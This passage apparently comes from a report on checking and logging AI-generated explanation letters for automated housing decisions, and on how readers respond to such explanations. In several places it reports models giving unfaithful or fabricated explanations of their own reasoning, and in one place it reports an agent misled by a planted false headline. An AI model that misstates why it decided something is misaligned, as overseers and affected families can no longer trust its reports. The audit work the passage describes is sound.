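People would take too long to read thousands of letters, so organisations often use a second language model as a judge. Most judges in the experiments described earlier did little better than guessing, though some did well on narrower questions. A judge is most useful when it can compare the explanation with something definite. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), the judge is given the hint that researchers planted in a model's reasoning and classifies the model's later explanation as disclosing the hint, fabricated or evasive. For a real decision, nobody knows the cause in advance, so the judge can compare a letter only with the decision record.

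Another method is to score an explanation by how well it helps a language model predict the system's outputs in new cases, which avoids asking for an opinion. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses this method, as do Mayne and colleagues.

The judge should be a different model from the one that wrote the letters, because *FaithLens* (2025) found that models tend to give their own writing higher scores for readability. People also need to label a sample of letters without seeing the judge's verdicts. High agreement between the verdicts and these labels is not enough to show that the judge is reliable. Zaman and Srivastava's judge, which looked for mentions of a hint, matched human labels in 80 of 100 cases, fewer than it would have matched by always answering "no mention". Its low precision and recall imply that it found only 5 of about 16 real mentions.

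The agency should instead measure the judge's two kinds of error separately. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use them to correct the judge's pass rate:

true pass rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of explanations that the judge passes, q₁ is the share of good explanations it passes, and q₀ is the share of bad ones it rejects. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good explanations and rejects 70% of bad ones. If it passes 60% of all explanations, the corrected estimate of the share that are good is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 50%. If more than 75% of the explanations were good, p would be lower than the true share.

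The two error rates are also estimates. In one example with this judge, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human labels to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. If q₀ and q₁ add up to barely more than 1, the judge does little better than chance, and no realistic number of labels will help. Even a precise result describes only the letters as a group, so it can help an agency decide whether to release a new version but can't identify which letters are wrong.

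### How many cases to test

If a fraction f of all explanations fail, the chance of finding no failures in n random cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. An agency that finds no failures in 300 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately this upper limit, so an agency that wants to show a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 cases without a failure.

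One failure in 300 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. In arc42's monthly audit, finding no unsupported critical reasons in 500 decisions would put their rate below about 0.6%. The 98% criterion allows ten failures in those 500, in which case the true rate could be as high as 3.4%.

A limit of 1% may not be strict enough. An agency that sends 100,000 letters a year could be just under it and still send almost 1,000 wrong ones.

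The cases must also be a random sample of those the system will decide. Testing 300 clear scans from one office would show little about how the system handles phone photographs. If only 30 of the 300 applicants sent handwritten documents, finding no failures among those 30 would put the failure rate for handwritten cases below only about 10%. An imperfect judge also weakens the result. If the judge catches 70% of wrong explanations and finds none in 300 letters, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.4%.

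### What to log when the system decides

Ren and colleagues propose testing a log by whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including its inputs, the context the system retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. None of the trading-agent studies they reviewed recorded all five.

The nine fields of the housing record are enough to write the letters, but replaying the decision takes more. The agency should also store:

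- the exact documents and prompt that the model received, including any passages the system retrieved
- the dated version of the model, the settings actually sent to it, and the versions of all the other software
- every tool call, with what the system asked for and what came back
- the model's full reply before any software extracted a decision from it, along with errors and retries
- the letter as sent, and each change a person made to the draft or the decision

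Settings need to be logged carefully. Khatchadourian's logs listed a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of zero for the Anthropic models, although the program had never sent them that setting. Khatchadourian also notes that a hash can show that a value changed, but not what changed without the original content. An agency that logs only hashes of sensitive documents therefore has to keep the originals somewhere secure.

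*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording the alternatives and constraints at the time of a choice, and giving the log format its own version number. It also recommends noting whether missing evidence was withheld under a policy or never captured, since an auditor can ask to see only withheld evidence. Logging every word fragment, however, would make the decisions hard to find among thousands of entries. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a record of human review that includes the scores from before and after the review and an entry for every edit. The operator can use it to see which agent's arguments reviewers reject most often.

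The system should save a record of each decision before issuing it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether a software agent may use a tool and returns each decision only after saving a record of it. Shaw crashed, froze or disconnected parts of the system in 70 runs, and every decision that reached a user was in the log. A version that answered before it finished saving lost the records of seven decisions that users had already received.

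That log was a hash chain, in which each entry includes a code computed from the one before, so anyone can detect a change to an old entry. But the check doesn't detect missing entries at the end of the chain, because the remaining entries are still valid. An agency should therefore compare the number of letters it sent with the number of records it holds. The log should record delivery separately, since some of the decisions in Shaw's log reached users late or not at all.

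Saving first is slower and took about 45% of the server's time per decision. Running on a laptop, the service still handled about 58 decisions a second for one customer, far more than a housing agency needs.

The EU's AI Act requires organisations to keep high-risk systems' logs for at least six months, and Colorado requires them to keep compliance records for three years. An agency should keep the prompts and retrieved documents used in a decision for at least as long as someone can challenge it.

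### Why a rerun may give a different result

A rule system will give the same result from the same facts and rules, but a language model on a supplier's servers may give different answers to the same request, even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this is partly because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the order of additions depends on how many there are, so the answer to one request can depend on how busy the server is.

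The company sent a large Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for organisations that run their own models.

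*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these small differences hardly affect a token whose probability is near 0 or 1, but significantly affect one whose probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. Decisions on borderline applications, which people are especially likely to contest, may therefore be the hardest to reproduce.

The model may also have changed or disappeared. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on November 24, 2026, and will keep doing so regularly, so a log that contains only that name does not identify the version used. Dated versions are also retired. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on December 11, 2026, about 16 months after the date in its name. It gives at least six months' notice for most models, though some preview versions may get only two weeks. An agency that must keep records for three years will often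 still have them after the model is gone.

Stored reasoning can be difficult to reuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that reasoning from these models works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If an outside auditor sends it from another account, the service drops it and answers anyway, so she might believe she had replayed the decision when the model had reasoned from scratch. The guide also tells customers to leave out the temperature setting.

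Before release, the agency should run the tests that change inputs, and it should repeat them on a contested case while the same model is still available.

### Evidence held by suppliers

The organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't have the evidence to do so. A housing agency might buy its document reader from a software company that rents a language model from a developer. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped the result. The lender in the SCHUFA case had a similar problem.

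The agency's contract should require the supplier to return the exact model version with every result, give notice before changing anything, and keep its part of the record for as long as the agency must keep its own. It should also set a deadline for handing over that record, early enough for the agency to answer the applicant. If part of the record is a trade secret, the contract should at least let a court or regulator see it.

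A supplier's description of its own system still needs checking. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which the knowledge of models from 2026 ended three to six months earlier than their suppliers stated. An agency can run a fixed set of sample applications every week. If many results change at once, something in the chain has probably changed, whether or not the supplier announced it.

If a supplier won't provide the evidence, the agency can give the supplier's product a smaller role. For example, it can use a document reader of unknown design to find the balance on a statement, because staff can check the figure against the page. It should not buy an eligibility score from the same supplier if staff can't find out what went into it.

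### When an explanation fails a check

If a letter fails the first or second step, the agency should withhold both the letter and the automated decision, because the same mistake may have affected both. arc42's criteria require the agency to do this and send the application to a person whenever the system cannot match a factor to recorded data. The reviewer should see which check failed, because she might approve a well-written draft if that were all she saw.

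Shaw's service can safely block an agent's action when it cannot save a record. A housing system that did the equivalent would deny a family a home because of a database fault. It should instead withhold its decision and leave the application open, and the agency should tell the family about any delay. Shaw's service can let some actions proceed if waiting would do more harm, and mark the decision record as missing so that a person can review the action later.

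A failure in one of the later steps usually affects more than one letter. If changing the supposedly decisive facts doesn't change the decision, or if one group gets worse explanations, the agency should not release the new version. If that version is already in use, people should take over the affected type of decision until engineers have found the cause.

After sending an incorrect letter, the agency has to correct it and notify the family. If the stated reason was false but another ground still justifies the denial, the agency should send a new letter and allow a new appeal period, since the family may have used the first one to contest the wrong reason. If the denial itself was wrong, the agency should reverse it without waiting for an appeal.

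The agency also has to find everyone else affected. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented trading agent that reads a falsified headline, stores the belief that a company is doing well, and buys its shares on two later days. A reviewer traces the loss back to the headline, then follows the headline's effects forward to both purchases, and leaves an unrelated bond trade alone. In the housing case, the agency would similarly search for every denial made under a rule version that lacked an exception. The agency can rehearse this by planting a known fault in test records and counting how many affected decisions its reviewers find and how many unaffected ones they flag.

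## How readers use the explanations

A true explanation can still be useless to its reader. A reviewer may approve a wrong decision because the reasons look sensible, and a refused applicant may understand her letter but still be unable to challenge the decision. The usual quality scores are little help in detecting either problem. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023) found that a rationale's similarity to a reference text and the accuracy of the model that wrote it were both poor predictors of whether the rationale helped people answer questions. A better predictor was whether the rationale helped people answer similar questions that it had not covered.

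### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

Over-reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people advice from a system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but explaining it did not improve them further. The explanations only made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, studied 80 people checking facts and found that they also relied too much on a language model when its explanation was wrong.

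*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that separated the effect of explanations from the effect of sources. In it, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a language model that was right half the time. The model's answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Minutes per question (right answer / wrong answer) |
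|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 / 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 / 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.24 / 1.39 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.30 / 1.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points without lowering it for right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, which is probably why the wrong answers were so convincing even without an explanation.

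The effect also depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in three steps. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the model's answer. It was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, although the explanation made them more confident.

Explanations improved people's scores on questions from the US law school admission test. Participants in groups of 20 each answered ten questions with advice from a model that was right on six. The average score was 48.5% for those who saw only the model's answer and 72.5% for those who also saw its explanation. The explanation group corrected 47.5% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for the answer-only group. Readers can check a verbal argument against the question, which may be harder with a description of a visual pattern.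 Eligibility decisions are closer to the law school questions, but people missed more than half of the model's errors on those questions even with explanations.

The evidence from medicine is also mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. Those given GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given little more than the diagnosis.

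Some of that gain may have come from more accurate advice, since the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for that difference in accuracy. It disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, but that restriction also removed the cases where the advice made the most difference.

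A third format, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, did not clearly improve accuracy over working without AI. Radiologists who saw it accepted the model's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop considering others.

### Whether a convincing false explanation is worse than none

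An explanation can leave readers with fewer questions about an answer. In the experiment with 308 people, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question after 65% of the wrong answers given without an explanation and 28% of those given with one.

People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. In one contradictory explanation, Brazil was said to have more than two-thirds of South America's population, but the figures given work out to about half. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

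Citations can make readers more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the sources supported the model kept their answer in 23 of 25 of these cases, while those who thought at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder.

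There is also evidence against the claim. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents one click away. People used 36% of the wrong verdicts without an explanation and 32% or 39% with one, depending on its type, but the differences were not statistically significant. This study and the law school questions suggest that an explanation misleads less when the reader can easily check it.

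False beliefs can also be reversed. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had almost 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued for or against it. The models could both raise and lower belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage, but later corrections reversed the false beliefs. A correction letter might also work, though a family would still have lost the weeks it spent contesting the wrong reason.

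These experiments concern wrong answers. A runtime explanation can also give a false reason for a correct decision, and a reader who checks only whether the decision is right will not notice. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which people trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones when they saw the two kinds separately. The claim therefore holds best for readers who cannot check an explanation themselves. Most refused applicants are in that position, because they cannot rerun the system.

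### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Reviewers who look at one case at a time rarely notice bias. In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), 294 people acted as hiring managers and chose between pairs of candidates. In the middle third of the experiment, they received recommendations that always favoured men or always favoured women when a pair included both. They followed 70% of the recommendations when the candidates were similarly qualified, and only eight people reported noticing the bias.

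Some participants also saw a counterfactual, such as a statement that the system would have recommended the other candidate if her education had been better. The counterfactuals cited a qualification even though the candidate's sex had decided the recommendation. When participants later chose without AI, those who had seen only recommendations tended to favour the same sex as the system had, while those who had seen counterfactuals tended to favour the other. The explanations therefore changed people's choices without helping them detect the bias.

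Professionals do not seem much better at this. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

An explanation that reveals a system's bias can help if the reviewer wants to know about it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acting as loan officers overrode a system more often when explanations showed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the system's predictions and avoided the explanations. An agency that rewards reviewers only for speed could expect them to skip the explanations too.

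### What explanations do for the people affected

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports an experiment on whether explanations help people challenge credit decisions. The researchers asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine themselves as five loan applicants and accept or challenge each decision. Participants saw one of four explanations: all the data available to the algorithm, only the important factors, a combination of these, or the combination plus the exact rule.

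The overview of the data worked best on average. It helped people notice that the algorithm had ignored something relevant, but it made them worse at noticing that a figure was wrong. Belton and colleagues suggest that a wrong figure is harder to spot among many others, and that people who know the algorithm's logic may check whether it was followed and forget to ask whether it makes sense. For a benefits letter, these findings favour putting the few decisive figures first and the full list of data on a separate page.

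Readers' satisfaction with an explanation was a poor guide to how well they could judge the decision. People who received more information about how the algorithm worked felt more confident about challenging its decisions, but judged them less accurately. Palod and colleagues found that readers rated 83% of the explanations that argued only for the model's answer as helpful for understanding how the model reached it. This was the highest share for any type of explanation, yet these readers accepted the most wrong answers.

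The evidence is mixed on how much the style of an explanation affects perceived fairness. Belton and colleagues cite two studies from 2018. In one, the type of decision affected people's sense of justice more than the style of explanation did. In the other, which had 160 participants, the style did affect perceived fairness.

There seems to be no good experimental evidence on whether explanations change how often people appeal real decisions, or how often they win. A real appeal takes time and documents, so people's willingness to click a button to challenge an imaginary loan refusal may not predict whether they would appeal a real one. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that someone who fully understands a decision still needs access to evidence, a body that will hear the case, clear standards for success and an effective remedy. The argument is conceptual, but it suggests that a better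 explanation might have little effect where the hearing is inadequate.

A housing agency could run the missing experiment by randomly sending each refused family one of two accurate letters. It should count how many appeals succeed as well as how many are filed. Suppose 1,000 families receive each letter. Of those who get the first, 60 appeal and 12 win. Of those who get the second, 50 appeal and 25 win. The second letter leads to fewer appeals but about twice as many corrected decisions.

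### Design remedies and their cost in time

**Evidence without a recommendation.** Some researchers propose showing reviewers the evidence for and against each outcome and letting them decide. The experiments above showed evidence only alongside a recommendation, so they do not test this directly. In the closest result, agreement with wrong answers fell by ten percentage points when people saw sources but no explanation. People also took about 11 seconds longer per question when the answer was right and about 30 seconds longer when it was wrong.

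Reviewers have to look at the evidence for this to work. When the sources were links to outside websites, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, where the documents were in the same window, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants who received explanations opened fewer documents. An agency should therefore show the line from the bank statement next to the figure rather than link to the file.

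**Reasons on both sides.** Palod and colleagues gave groups of 25 people eight science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to check, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. People accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58.0% when they also saw an argument for it, and 46.9% when they saw arguments for and against. People who saw both arguments also accepted more right answers than those who saw only the answer. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be chance. Reading a second argument also takes the reviewer longer.

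A reviewer who records her own view before seeing the system's cannot simply copy it. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that designs which force people to think in this way can reduce over-reliance. They don't prevent it completely. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, but still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. Deciding first may also make people ignore good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped doctors considerably before they had formed a hypothesis and hardly at all afterwards. This remedy also takes the most time, because the reviewer has to work through the whole file unaided.

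Cutting words is not enough to make an explanation useful, although *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* links conciseness with usefulness. The radiologists' step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words and the lists of diagnoses, which helped less, averaged 209, so length hardly explains the difference in how much they helped. Palod and colleagues found that people who saw a summary of a model's reasoning judged 56.2% of answers correctly, compared with 60.4% for those who saw all of it. If a short explanation omits the source of a figure, the reviewer may spend the reading time it saved looking for that source.

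**Letting the reader ask questions.** *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports a small preliminary study in which 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again using follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. Participants kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected it in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Reading the extra replies took time and brought little benefit.

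**Warnings.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the cases contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light is quick to read, but it will be green on a case with an error if all three models miss that error.

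Training may also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when their instructions encouraged them to question the system's recommendations.

### Measuring whether human review changes anything

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out that a review can change the outcome only if the reviewer has the time, authority and information to correct the system. Without these, she only approves what the system has done, even if the law requires a real review and she has signed the file. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing on human oversight, includes the reviewer's authority to decide in its list of things organisations tend to assume.

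The override rate, the share of decisions that reviewers reverse, is easy to calculate. A rate near zero over thousands of cases is a warning sign, unless the system is almost always right. But a higher rate is not necessarily better. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 firms in which managers who more often made exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations tended to hire worse employees. Very different reviews can also produce the same rate, as two invented offices show.

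| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong denials among them | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong denials reversed | 36 | 6 |
| Correct denials reversed | 9 | 39 |
| Override rate | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Office A catches 60% of the wrong denials and Office B only 10%. In real work nobody knows which 60 denials are wrong, so the agency has to plant some errors. It can mix test files with known answers into the reviewers' normal work. Some of these files contain a misread balance or an overlooked sale listing, and others contain no error. The agency then calculates the share of wrong denials that reviewers reverse and the share of correct ones they leave alone. The test files must not lead to letters to real families.

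*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. An agency therefore needs to test even its experienced reviewers.

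A blind comparison shows how much the system's decision influences reviewers. The agency gives the same 100 files to two groups of reviewers and hides the system's decision from one group. If reviewers who see a denial uphold it in 98 files, but those who see only the documents deny 88, seeing the decision probably accounts for about ten of the denials. Recording the time spent on each file helps explain such a gap, because a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a file cannot have checked a bank statement, a deed and an income declaration.

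The sample has to be large enough to support a conclusion. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 46% to 72%. The planted errors should also be about as rare as errors in normal work. Participants in these experiments often saw wrong advice in a third or half of the cases, and a reviewer who sees one error in 50 files may be less alert.
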